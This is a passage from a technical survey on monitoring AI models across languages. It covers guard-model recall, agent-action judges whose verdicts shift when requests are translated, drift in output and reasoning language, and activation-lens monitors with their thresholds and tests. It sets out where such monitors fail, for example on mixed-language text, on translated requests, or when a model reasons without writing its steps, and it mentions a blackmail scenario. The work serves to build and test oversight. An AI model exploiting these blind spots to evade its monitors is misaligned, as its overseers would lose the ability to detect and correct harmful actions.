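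| Guard | Recall, basic requests | Recall, harder requests | False positives, harder requests | Average F1 on six other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 46% | 47% | 45% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% | 4% | 0% | 0.69 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 2% | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 72% | 0% | 0.71 |
| BabelGuard-7B | 99% | 97% | 19% | 0.82 |

F1 alone is misleading for the harder requests. Llama-Guard-3-1B scored 0.47 and Qwen3Guard 0.08, but Llama-Guard flagged safe and unsafe requests at nearly the same rate, so its flags did almost nothing to distinguish them. Qwen3Guard missed nearly all the unsafe requests but raised hardly any false alarms.

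Language is only part of the reason the general guards have low recall. Some of the rules concern the obligations of AI developers, which a guard trained to detect violence or self-harm is not built to enforce. BabelGuard-7B and gpt-oss-safeguard also received the relevant rule with each request, while the others used only their built-in categories. BabelGuard had another advantage because it was trained on data from the same process. The labels are also imperfect. They came from agreement among language models, and human annotators agreed with them 81.6% of the time on average.

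The six other test sets show more fairly whether multilingual training helps, although two of them come from developers of guards in the comparison. On MultiJail, the collection of translated harmful prompts described earlier, Llama-Guard-3-8B had an F1 of 0.63. PolyGuard-Qwen, trained for 17 languages, scored 0.78, and BabelGuard-7B and Nvidia's multilingual Nemotron guard scored 0.85. Small guards can also do reasonably well. The HaloGuard model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 86.1 out of 100 on two multilingual evaluations, each built from a different pool of English prompts.

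These are averages across languages, so they could hide poor results in some of them. None of the 13 settings in BabelSafe covers a language with as little training data as Twi or Amharic.

Some guard models also score lower on text that mixes languages. One of the six sets, CSRT, consists of harmful prompts that switch between languages within a single request. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B scored 0.77 on MultiJail but 0.56 on CSRT, and gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 0.80 to 0.63, while PolyGuard-Qwen rose from 0.78 to 0.81. The two sets may differ in other ways too, so the drops are only a rough measure of the effect of mixing languages.

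### Language models as judges

A developer can also instruct a general language model to judge what another model is doing. Companies increasingly use such judges on agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. The judge examines the user's request, the agent's actions so far and its proposed next action, then allows or blocks that action.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, isolated the effect of the request's language on 19 monitors. Most were general models given the same instructions, and four were purpose-built for agents. The test set contained 1,220 labelled agent steps, 868 safe and 352 unsafe, from only 58 user requests. They translated the requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and left everything else in English, so the right verdict on each step stayed the same.

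Monitors change some verdicts even when the requests are not translated. When the researchers altered only the spaces in the English requests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts and GLM 5.2 changed 6.1%. GLM 5.2 changed 6.5% in Turkish, so nearly all of its Turkish changes were noise. The researchers therefore subtracted each monitor's noise from its result. For the nine monitors with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the remaining share of changed verdicts averaged 1.5% in French, 2.1% in German, 3.1% in Turkish, 4.2% in Swahili and 4.4% in Amharic. For every monitor that reacted at all, rewording the requests in English had a smaller effect than translating them.

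A changed verdict can be an improvement or a mistake. The table shows what happened to errors in Amharic, with changes in percentage points.

| Monitor | Recall, English | Change in Amharic | False positives, English | Change in Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | −7.4 | 17.2% | −1.4 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B (purpose-built) | 89.2% | +0.3 | 7.1% | +1.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | 0 | 30.3% | +2.8 |
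| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | +1.7 | 33.8% | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 0 | 1.2% | 0 |

For Nemotron Nano, the drop means about 26 more missed attacks among the 352 unsafe steps. For the larger Nemotron, the rise in false positives means about 43 more blocked steps among the 868 safe ones. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that only monitors with fewer than 10 billion parameters had a statistically significant loss of recall under translation, while open models with 12 to 30 billion mostly blocked more safe steps. Part of this pattern may come from how readily the monitors blocked steps in English. Gemma 4 12B already blocked every unsafe step in English and nearly a third of the safe ones, so its scores for unsafe steps could fall a long way before it missed any.

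Calibration is another possible cause. A monitor is well calibrated if about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 are unsafe, but a monitor that is well calibrated in English may not be in German. ShieldAgent, one of the purpose-built monitors, wrongly blocked 43.8% of safe steps in English. With German requests, the figure fell by 7.6 points and recall hardly changed. Translation seems to have accidentally corrected an overly strict threshold, so this result gives no reason to expect the same effect in another language.

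The larger commercial models' verdicts barely changed with the language of the user's request, but this doesn't prove that the models read all five languages equally well. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same 3,660 verdicts when the researchers removed the request. It evidently judged the steps from the agent's English reasoning and actions, so the language of the request could not matter. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts also didn't change significantly, but the researchers tested it only in German, French and Turkish.

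The mixture of languages may itself have caused some of the errors. In about 60% of the steps, the agent's earlier text repeated most of the original English request. TS-Guard changed 4.1% of its verdicts on those steps and 2.4% on the others, after subtracting noise, perhaps because the translated request no longer seemed to match the English repetition. Monitors that mainly blocked more safe steps changed more verdicts on the steps without this repetition, as if the foreign request alone looked suspicious. Both explanations come from an analysis the researchers did afterwards. An agent that reasoned in Turkish about a Turkish request would not create this mismatch, but it would give the monitor more Turkish to read.

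Results for individual requests can also differ sharply from the average. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps for a request to recommend a highly rated hotel in Paris when the request was in English, and 92% when it was in Turkish. Because there were only 58 requests, a few like this one can shift the overall result, and the researchers warn that their error margins are probably too narrow.

### Translating before classifying

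If a monitor works best in English, the obvious remedy is to translate everything into English first. The developer can then keep one monitor and one threshold, and the text is closer to the examples the monitor learned from. Demirkiran and Ernstberger list translation as a possible remedy but did not test it.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) offers indirect evidence that a judge might understand text better after it is translated into English. In one experiment, researchers took reasoning that a model had written in Swahili or Telugu and inserted it while the model answered the same questions in other languages. The answers were usually more accurate if the researchers had first translated the reasoning into English. The translation was meant to keep the content the same, so the models apparently made better use of that content in English. The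 evidence is indirect because solving a problem is a different task from spotting a threat.

Translation helps only if the harmful meaning survives it. Suppose that it survives in a share $q$ of harmful texts, and that the monitor's recall is $R_{\text{en}}$ on those and $R_{\text{lost}}$ on the rest. The overall recall is then

$$R = q\,R_{\text{en}} + (1-q)\,R_{\text{lost}}$$

With invented values of 85% for $q$, 90% for $R_{\text{en}}$ and 0 for $R_{\text{lost}}$, recall is 76.5%. That is better than a monitor that catches 60% in the original language, but worse than one that catches 80%. Translation should therefore help most where the monitor is weak and the translation software is good. But low-resource languages tend to be difficult for both, as with the badly translated isiXhosa and isiZulu test prompts in the previous section.

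Even good translation software can drop a decisive detail. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) examined cases where a model answered correctly when it reasoned in the language of the question but incorrectly when it reasoned in English. In one case, the model's English reasoning changed "two letters to each of them" to two letters in total. A similar error could turn a threat against several people into a vague remark. Zhao and colleagues wrote their test cases in each language from the start because translation often loses expressions and cultural references that matter for safety.

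Text that mixes languages also complicates translation. A program that assigns one language to a whole message may label it English and leave a Swahili sentence in the middle untranslated. Translation also doesn't settle which verdict is right when the original and its translation lead to different verdicts, as they often did for Claude Sonnet's Yoruba replies in the previous section.

### Why a model answers in another language

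A developer cannot assume that a model will reply in the language of the prompt. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, measured how often two open models, Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B, replied in the intended language. They ran a language-identification program on the models' responses to multiple-choice questions (MMLU), arithmetic problems (MGSM) and reading comprehension questions (XQuAD). The table gives the results for Qwen.

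| Test | Intended language, prompt in one language | Task score | Intended language, English instructions | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.2% | 51.8 | 8.4% | 60.5 |
| MGSM | 65.6% | 66.6 | 6.8% | 57.0 |
| XQuAD | 81.1% | 55.5 | 11.0% | 52.7 |

Qwen could often solve a problem and still answer in the wrong language. Results for prompts entirely in one language are better evidence of unwanted drift than the more striking figures for English instructions, because someone who writes instructions in English may be happy with an English answer. Even with single-language prompts, though, language identification programs can misjudge short answers.

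To find which layers determine Qwen's output language, Tamo and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer and identified the language of the decoded words. English dominated most layers whatever the language of the prompt. The intended language overtook English only after layer 55 of 64, and with English instructions it did not overtake English even then. They also compared activations for the same prompt in different languages. From layer 6 to layer 55, the cosine similarity between English and Spanish or French was close to 0.99, and between English and Hindi it was just under 0.9. After layer 55, the activations for different languages began to diverge.

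This suggests that drift happens when the late layers fail to convert a largely finished answer into the intended language. The researchers tested this by retraining only Qwen's last two layers, about 1.5 billion of its 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with English instructions, the share of replies in the intended language rose from 8.4% to 99.6%, almost the same as after retraining the whole model. Retraining randomly chosen layers also produced the right language 98.3% of the time, but the task score fell to 1.7. Developers can therefore correct the output language in the last layers without damaging the rest of the model.

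Tamo and colleagues also report that middle-layer activations stayed essentially the same after the retraining. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they had frozen those layers, and later layers cannot affect earlier ones while a model reads a prompt.

BLOOM, by contrast, had no strong tendency towards English, and the lens gave unstable readings in its middle layers. In layers 24 to 30, the similarity between English and Arabic activations fell to 0.36. BLOOM also drifted more when the instructions were in English, so English-dominated middle layers are not the only possible cause of drift.

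When a model drifts into English while answering a prompt in another language, an English-trained guard may benefit, since English is the language it handles best. But a monitor that chose its word list or threshold by the language of the prompt would choose the wrong one. Drift away from English, as when Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message, is more worrying for a monitor built around English.

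### When written reasoning changes language

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitoring these steps for signs that a model intends to misbehave is promising, but that it misses some cases and could easily stop working as developers change how they train models.

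Models sometimes change language partway through this reasoning. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) cites earlier work in which they fell back to English or Chinese without being told to. There is no reliable general rate, but the LINGUAMAP results give a rough idea for one model, because the responses were meant to contain reasoning as well as an answer. About a third of Qwen-3-32B's responses to arithmetic problems were mainly in the wrong language, even when the prompt was in a single language. That average includes English as well as French and Japanese, so the share was probably higher in French and Japanese alone, and it doesn't separate switches in the reasoning from switches in the answer.

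Models probably mix languages because of their training. They see far more reasoning in English than in most other languages, and a reward for correct answers doesn't discourage mixing. Some models, including Mistral's Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1, were trained with a separate reward for language consistency to suppress it. This fits the explanation but doesn't show how much mixing such a reward prevents.

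The effect on accuracy depends on the language and the problem. The experiment with translated Swahili and Telugu reasoning suggests that English can help a model use its own reasoning steps, while the letters example shows how English can introduce an error. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* also describes models trained to reason in German, French, Italian and Spanish with little loss of performance. Good results therefore do not always require reasoning in English, at least for languages with plenty of training data.

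No published study appears to have measured how much recall a monitor loses when reasoning changes language. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) comes closest by scoring how legible the reasoning is. The score drops to zero if the reasoning leaves the language of the prompt, even when a model answers a Chinese question by reasoning in English. The researchers chose this rule because they think a monitor should flag unexpected switches, and they acknowledge that it may not suit tasks such as translation. A monitor trained in English might well have higher recall on that English reasoning than on Chinese reasoning, so a legibility score of zero doesn't show how many cases a monitor would miss. A switch from English to Chinese could plausibly reduce the same monitor's recall, but the size of the reduction is conjecture.

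The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned in December 2026 that these models are becoming harder to oversee. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. In the abstract of the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The abstract does not mention language, and neither does the account of the findings in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

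According to that account, the institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their working. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best model tested before it, the equivalent figure was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning would have nothing to examine in such cases, so translation would not help.

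## Building and testing a monitor that covers several languages

A monitor that reads activations can work even when a model doesn't write down any of its reasoning. Its builders have to decide which concept it should detect, find out how that concept appears in each language, and test the monitor on examples with known answers.

### From a concept to a list of tokens

The concept should be defined precisely enough that two people would label the same examples the same way. For example, "the model treats a document, message or search result as fabricated" is a better definition than "fake", a word the model can also produce while answering a question about fake leather. The harmless test cases should include text that merely names the concept. In two of three tasks in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mentioning something in a prompt was enough to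 put it in the J-lens readout on most trials.

The builder also has to choose where in the text to read. In an example from the J-lens paper, a user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and adds that the pain is gone. At the word "is", well before the reply, the lens showed "safe" and "maximum" for the ordinary dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. A monitor that starts at the reply would miss these early signs. Reading the user's message would have gained little before the model was trained as an assistant, when the lens showed words like "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

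Native speakers can work from the concept's definition, rather than from the English list, and write down the words they would use, including slang, inflected forms and alternative scripts. A program then runs each word through the tokenizer with and without a leading space or capital letter. Any form that is a single token goes on the monitor's list. If the tokenizer splits a word, its first token is worth including only if it rarely appears for other reasons.

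A translator will not think of some of the forms a concept takes inside a model. *Verbalizable Representations* describes a feature that responds to the idea of a game, along with common French words, and promotes "j", the start of the French "jeu". It promotes that sound in Latin, Cyrillic, Japanese, Devanagari and Arabic script, although French is written in Latin script. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens* found 大概率 ("most likely") in the readout of Qwen 3.6 27B when the model was about to hedge its answer to an open question. A translator starting from the English word "hedge" would probably not suggest that phrase, but suppressing its token made the model commit to one answer more often.

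The builder can find such forms by running the lens over a lot of text and recording which tokens appear. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens* sampled 500 to 1,000 texts from each of many collections, including web text in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Arabic. It counted a token as firing on a text if the token reached the lens's top 20 at any position in roughly the middle two thirds of the layers. Filters then removed tokens that fired on few texts or that a program could predict from the surrounding words, and a language model and human readers judged the rest. The search produced fewer useful tokens than the researchers had hoped, but they were looking for any interesting token rather than for tokens related to a particular concept.

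With a defined concept, the builder can compare two sets of texts in the same language:

$$\text{difference}(t, L) = \text{share of positive texts where } t \text{ fires} - \text{share of harmless texts where } t \text{ fires}$$

If 假 fires on 60 of 100 Chinese texts containing fabricated material and on 5 of 100 similar genuine ones, the difference is 55 percentage points. In a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, some will score well by chance, so the high-scoring tokens need a second check on new texts.

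*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses another technique that would work here. Given a direction in the activations, it either ranks all tokens by how well their J-lens directions match it, or looks for a small set of J-lens directions that approximately add up to it. A builder could apply this to the average difference in activations between positive and harmless texts in each language. The small set may be more useful than the ranking, which can fill up with near-synonyms.

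### Combining the scores

The monitor now has a score for every form on the list and needs a single number. Averaging is a poor choice because unused forms pull the score down, as described earlier. The usual alternatives are the maximum and the log-sum-exp:

$$S_{\max} = \max_f s_f \qquad\qquad S_{\text{LSE}} = \log \sum_f e^{s_f}$$

Here $s_f$ is the score of form $f$ minus the average score of some unrelated control words. If the scores are log-probabilities, the log-sum-exp is the logarithm of the forms' total probability, so it doesn't depend on how that probability is split among the forms. The table uses invented scores and a threshold of 10.

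| Readout | Average | Maximum | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| One form scores 11 and three score 0 | 2.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Four forms score 9.7 each | 9.7 | 9.7 | 11.1 |
| Harmless text, 4 forms score 2 each | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Harmless text, 400 forms score 2 each | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

The maximum misses the second case, where several languages share the concept. The log-sum-exp catches it, but it also adds up the background scores of a long list. With $n$ forms it can exceed the maximum by as much as $\log n$, which is 1.4 for 4 forms and 6.0 for 400. A multiplier $\beta$ gives a compromise:

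$$S_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_f e^{\beta s_f}$$

The excess is now at most $(\log n)/\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, the second readout scores 10.4 and still raises a flag, while the harmless text with 400 forms scores only 5.0. As $\beta$ grows, the result approaches the maximum. The builder should choose $\beta$ using examples outside the final test.

Applying softmax to the watched words alone saves computing scores for the rest of the vocabulary, but it hides whether any of the watched words scores highly, because softmax always produces probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a user asks about the weather in London, and "bomb", "attack" and "weapon" have raw scores of 1, 0 and 0. Softmax over these three words gives "bomb" 58%, the same as if the scores were 11, 10 and 10. Subtracting the scores of control words from the raw scores avoids this problem and takes little more computation.

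### What a longer list costs in false alarms

Every token added to a list is another chance to flag harmless text. If each of $n$ tokens has a false-positive rate of $p$, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each token's false-alarm rate $p$ is 0.1%, a list of 30 tokens flags about 3% of harmless texts and a list of 300 flags about 26%. To bring the longer list back to 3%, the builder would have to cut $p$ to 0.01% by raising the thresholds, and the monitor would then miss more cases.

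However, words with related meanings tend to appear in the readout together. Anthropic's researchers had a model read lists of 80 words and checked which of them appeared in the top 25 of the readout. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any time. When they all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all of them were present after the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. Translations and synonyms of "fake" probably appear together in a similar way, so 300 of them would flag fewer harmless texts than the 26% expected if they were independent. If all 300 fired on the same texts, the rate would still be 0.1%. But forms that always fire together also catch the same true cases, so most of them add nothing.

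The builder can measure what each token contributes by removing one at a time and counting the true cases and false alarms that disappear. If a token catches no cases that the others miss and causes several false alarms, the builder should remove it, even if it is a perfect translation.

Reading many positions further increases a monitor's chance of a false alarm. At a false alarm rate of 3% per position, a conversation with 50 independent positions would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring positions tend to resemble each other, but the builder should still measure false alarms per conversation if someone will have to review whole conversations.

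### A threshold for each language

One threshold is unlikely to suit every language, because a score that is unusual in English may be normal in Korean. Languages differ in how many word forms they have on the list, how their words divide into tokens, and how the model represents ordinary conversation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reports a difference of the last kind, judging by its title.

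To set a threshold for a language, the builder scores harmless conversations in that language and picks the score that only an acceptable share of them exceed. For a 1% false-positive rate, 10 out of 1,000 conversations would exceed it. With only 200 conversations, the threshold depends on the two highest scores, which makes it unreliable. Even if none of the 200 exceeds the threshold, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level.

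Equal false-positive rates do not guarantee equal recall, because the signal may be weaker in some languages. Lowering the threshold for those languages until recall matches would wrongly flag more of their speakers' harmless conversations, which reviewers would then have to read. Whoever sets the thresholds has to weigh recall against false positives for each language.

Separate thresholds also require the monitor to know which language it is reading, and a conversation can contain several. If a question is in English and the reply is in Chinese, the monitor can score each separately. When the language of a passage is unclear, using the lowest of the plausible thresholds protects recall but causes more false alarms.

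### Testing on parallel examples

A fair comparison needs the same cases in every language. Each positive example should have a harmless counterpart that differs as little as possible, like the two Tylenol doses, where only a number changes. Native speakers then check whether the translation keeps the meaning, whether the label is still right, and whether anyone would write it that way. If they reject an item in one language, the builder should drop it from the comparison in every language. A smaller set of examples written directly in each language can show whether the monitor works only on translated prose.

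The test also needs material that does not fit into one language, such as messages that switch languages halfway, replies in a different language from the prompt, and Hindi or Arabic written in Latin letters. It should exclude any examples used to choose the tokens or thresholds.

With 200 positive examples in a language and a measured recall $r$ of 90%, the approximate 95% interval is

$$r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}} = 90\% \pm 4.2 \text{ points}$$

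True recall could therefore plausibly be between 86% and 94%. With 50 examples, the margin would be 8.3 points. The margin accounts for chance in which examples were selected for the test, but not for wrong labels or for examples that are easier than real cases.

Parallel examples make a comparison between languages more precise. Suppose the monitor catches 180 of 200 cases in English and 160 in Swahili, with 24 caught only in English and 4 only in Swahili. The difference in recall is 10 points. Treating the two sets as unrelated would give a margin of 6.9 points, while comparing each case with its own translation gives 5.0:

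$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{(24+4) - (24-4)^2/200}}{200} = 5.0 \text{ points}$$

The 24 cases are also worth reading one by one, because some may contain a form missing from the list and others may be prompts the model did not understand. Asking the model a simple comprehension question in the same language helps tell these apart. If the model cannot identify the topic of a Twi message, its activations may not contain a concept that any monitor could find.

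Labeling is harder when the concept is the model's own suspicion or intention, because a native speaker can check the text but not how the model interprets it. Earlier validations of the test-awareness score avoided this problem by changing something that should affect the score, such as making a test look more like real use. Repeating those changes in each language would show whether the monitor responds to them equally. It would not measure recall exactly, because nobody knows the true number of cases.

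### When the model changes

A lens is fitted to one version of a model. *U-Space* (2026), which presents a method for reading a model's uncertainty, notes that the average Jacobian is specific to a checkpoint, a saved state of the model's weights. The method's readings also varied substantially with depth, although it used a layer two thirds of the way through every model. After further training, the builder should therefore refit the lens, check that the chosen layers still work, and run the parallel test again. If the tokenizer changes, the builder should also rebuild the list.

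Compression may matter too. Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes a way to compare J-lens readouts of danger across models and quantization levels, using a lens averaged over 100 prompts. Developers who test a monitor on the full model should repeat the test on the compressed model that users will get.

Refitting a lens takes fairly little compute. On GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019, fitting one on 100 prompts takes about 40 minutes on one modest data-centre GPU. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the random error. The error at layer 4 of 24 was about four times the error at layer 20, so fitting the lens at layer 4 to the same precision would take roughly 16 times as many prompts. The prompts should come from the languages the monitor will cover, or the builder should at least check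 whether a mixed set changes the results.

Someone building a monitor should compare versions of the J-lens on known hidden concepts in several languages and ignore how well they predict the model's output. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens was the worst of three lenses at predicting the next token but the best at finding concepts the model had not written. On GPT-2 medium, the uncorrected J-lens also predicted the next token less well than the logit lens did. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $J_\ell$ improved its predictions, but this adjustment also pulls the J-lens towards the logit lens.

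### What a word list costs to run

Scoring a few listed words is much cheaper than producing the full readout. A model with $L$ layers and $d$ numbers per activation needs about $24Ld^2$ operations to process a token, leaving out attention scores and the final unembedding. If the builder has computed the J-lens directions in advance, scoring $C$ listed tokens at $K$ layers takes another $2KCd$. The added share is

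$$\frac{2KCd}{24Ld^2} = \frac{KC}{12Ld}$$

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers and activations of 1,024 numbers, so reading a list of 1,000 vocabulary tokens at five layers adds 1.7% to the model's computation. Reading the entire vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would add 17% at one layer and roughly four times the model's computation at all 24. In practice, the monitor also adds a delay of at least about 1.2%, however short the list, because the GPU takes time to start each extra operation.

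A full readout adds proportionally less computation in large models, because their vocabularies are small relative to the rest of the computation. In a model with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per activation and 128,000 tokens, a full readout at 24 layers would add about 42% to the computation, while reading out 1,000 listed tokens at the same layers would add 0.3%. Going from 30 tokens to 300 to cover more languages therefore adds almost no computation, but it brings more false alarms and more testing work.

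The precomputed directions skip the lens's step of rescaling the activation before unembedding. Skipping it doesn't change how tokens rank at a given position, but it changes the size of their scores, so a fixed threshold could be stricter at some positions than at others. Calculating the scale requires multiplying the activation by $J_\ell$, which adds another 0.35% per layer on GPT-2 medium. A monitor that uses a threshold should probably include this step.

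### Monitoring a feature instead of a token

The "limit" feature showed that one direction can cover several forms of a word, including forms nobody thought to list. But it is hard to find the right feature and know what it represents.

People usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. This would have been misleading for the fabricated-content feature in the J-lens paper. Its top texts were about neutron capture by bismuth, a conference on graph algorithms in Tallinn and the Hubble constant, so "technical writing" would have been a natural label. The J-lens readout suggested a better label, but someone building a monitor would still have to check such a feature on positive and harmless examples in each language, because a sparse autoencoder may have learned one feature for fabricated English text and another for fabricated Chinese text.

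Parallel examples can also help to find the features. For each neuron, Xie and colleagues calculated the difference $\Delta$ between its average activity on unsafe and safe prompts and divided it by the neuron's normal variation $\rho$. They then combined the two measures:

$$\text{score} = z\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\rho}\right) + z(\Delta)$$

The function $z$ puts each measure on a common scale within one part of the network. The first term gives higher scores to neurons that separate the two groups cleanly, and the second to neurons that respond strongly. Neurons that ranked highly in all six languages formed the "safety kernel" described earlier.

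The safety kernel has been tested in several languages as a target for interventions and training, but not as a monitor. It is also unclear how much searching each language separately helps. After safety training restricted to the kernel, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 4.4% of MultiJail prompts, averaged across four languages. A rival method that selects neurons by their overlap with English gave the same figure. In Gemma 2 9B, training the kernel led to fewer harmful answers than the rival method, 1.4% against 2.8%.

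### Reading whole words and phrases

The template lens, which Anthropic's researchers propose in the same paper, gives a direction to words that are several tokens long. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged the activations at the last position. They then compared this average $\mu_w$ with the average $\mu$ for all words:

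$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how activations normally vary, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. The resulting direction separates contexts where the model is about to output the word from those where it isn't.

In the blackmail scenario, the template lens showed the whole word "blackmail". It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, which would help a lot in languages whose words the tokenizer splits. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer too early. A few words also appeared near the top across many unrelated texts, so the researchers removed them.

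No published test appears to compare the template lens across languages. If the average $\mu$ subtracted from templates for Swahili words came from English passages, every template would partly encode "this text is in Swahili", and the monitor would flag harmless Swahili text. Subtracting the average for Swahili words instead should remove most of that language signal.

A builder has to choose the template lens's words in advance, but the oracle lens generates its own phrases. One model proposes phrases for an activation, and another converts them into directions like those of the template lens. Training rewards the first model for phrases whose directions add up to the activation. At the sign-off of an email in the blackmail scenario, the output included "blackmail him by revealing", which shows who is doing what more clearly than a list of separate words can. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases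 accounted for 31% of the variation in activations, after rescaling. The oracle lens's published examples do not compare languages either, and a program would still have to decide which phrases to flag.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) proposes Concept Lens, a method that needs less compute. It takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens, such as "black", and has the model use the original text to complete them into candidates like "black hole". It then puts each candidate into a fixed prompt, which contains an instruction to remember the concept followed by a sentence stating the capital of France. The activations during that unrelated sentence, minus their usual values, give a direction for the candidate. The method scores each candidate by how well its direction matches the activation under study.

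The test of Concept Lens used five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and 2,400 prompts, each involving an unstated concept that spans several tokens. Rank@10 is the share of prompts for which the right concept reached the top ten at any of the chosen layers. Concept Lens averaged 36.6% with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, a newer variant that works better in early layers, while the template lens averaged 21.7%.

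Most of that gap matters little for a monitor. The template lens had only 25.7% of the target concepts in its vocabulary, so it could not have scored higher than that. When Gong and colleagues gave every method the right concept as a candidate, the template lens scored 67.5% to 80.8%, depending on the model, and Concept Lens with the J-lens scored 80.2% to 98.8%. This second test is usually closer to how a monitor is used, because the builder already knows which concepts to look for. Concept Lens still did better, but its lead was under three points on the two largest models. The results also don't show how often a listed concept would reach the top ten on harmless text.

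Gong and colleagues estimate what each method takes to prepare, in hours on an A100, a common data-centre GPU.

| Method | What it can read | Preparation for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Template lens | Words chosen in advance | 20–30 hours, plus $1,500–$2,000 for generated text |
| Concept Lens | Phrases, proposed or supplied | 0.1 hours, if a lens already exists |
| Oracle lens | Free phrases | 2,000–4,000 hours for one layer |

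Concept Lens takes about 4 seconds to read 52 layers, which is too slow for every token of live traffic. A monitor with a fixed list of concepts could compute their directions beforehand and skip most of that work. The main results do not compare languages, but the same method could test whether the Amharic and English phrases for a concept, each placed in the fixed prompt, produce similar directions, and whether both directions match activations from Amharic text.

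### Describing an activation in sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the autoencoders mentioned earlier, which each consist of two copies of a model trained together. One copy turns an activation into an explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. The finished pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

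The autoencoder writes its explanations in English, even when an activation is closest to a word in another language. A program can therefore search the explanations for English words and find a concept that a lens would show as 假, provided the explanation mentions it.

The automated auditing test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used six transcripts. On four of them, the AI investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with the autoencoder. But on the one where an English-speaking user got a reply in Russian, it scored 6.0 out of 10 with the J-lens and 9.9 with the autoencoder.

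The difference came partly from the claim that the model represented the user as Russian before reaching the word "vodka". The investigator rejected this claim because the J-lens readout at those positions showed only "generic multilingual concept translations". Adding "Russian" in ten languages to a word list would not have helped, since none of those words appeared in the readout. The relevant information was the model's guess about the user, which the individual words in the readout did not express. The investigator also saw only the top 25 tokens from one layer, so a wider search might have found more.

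The 9.9 does not measure accuracy, however, because the correct answers came from the autoencoder. Some independent evidence supports the general picture, though it does not confirm what the model represented at each word before "vodka". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian, so "vodka" did not cause the switch. They then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, which would teach a model to detect hints of a user's native language.

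The same study comes closest to a multilingual test of these autoencoders. In five transcripts where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the researchers searched the explanations for names of languages. The right language appeared well before the reply, and other foreign languages were almost never mentioned. But all five prompts were in English, so the result is little evidence of recall when users write in other languages. Translating the explanations into French before reconstruction only slightly worsened the reconstruction, which suggests that their meaning matters more than their wording, but doesn't show that the autoencoder explains activations from French text as well as those from English text.

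Anyone can check an explanation's invented details against the text, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that invented claims about the model's reasoning would be harder to catch. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recur at several positions. A stronger reason for caution is that good reconstruction doesn't prove an explanation is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B whose training began with implausible statements. It ended up reconstructing activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

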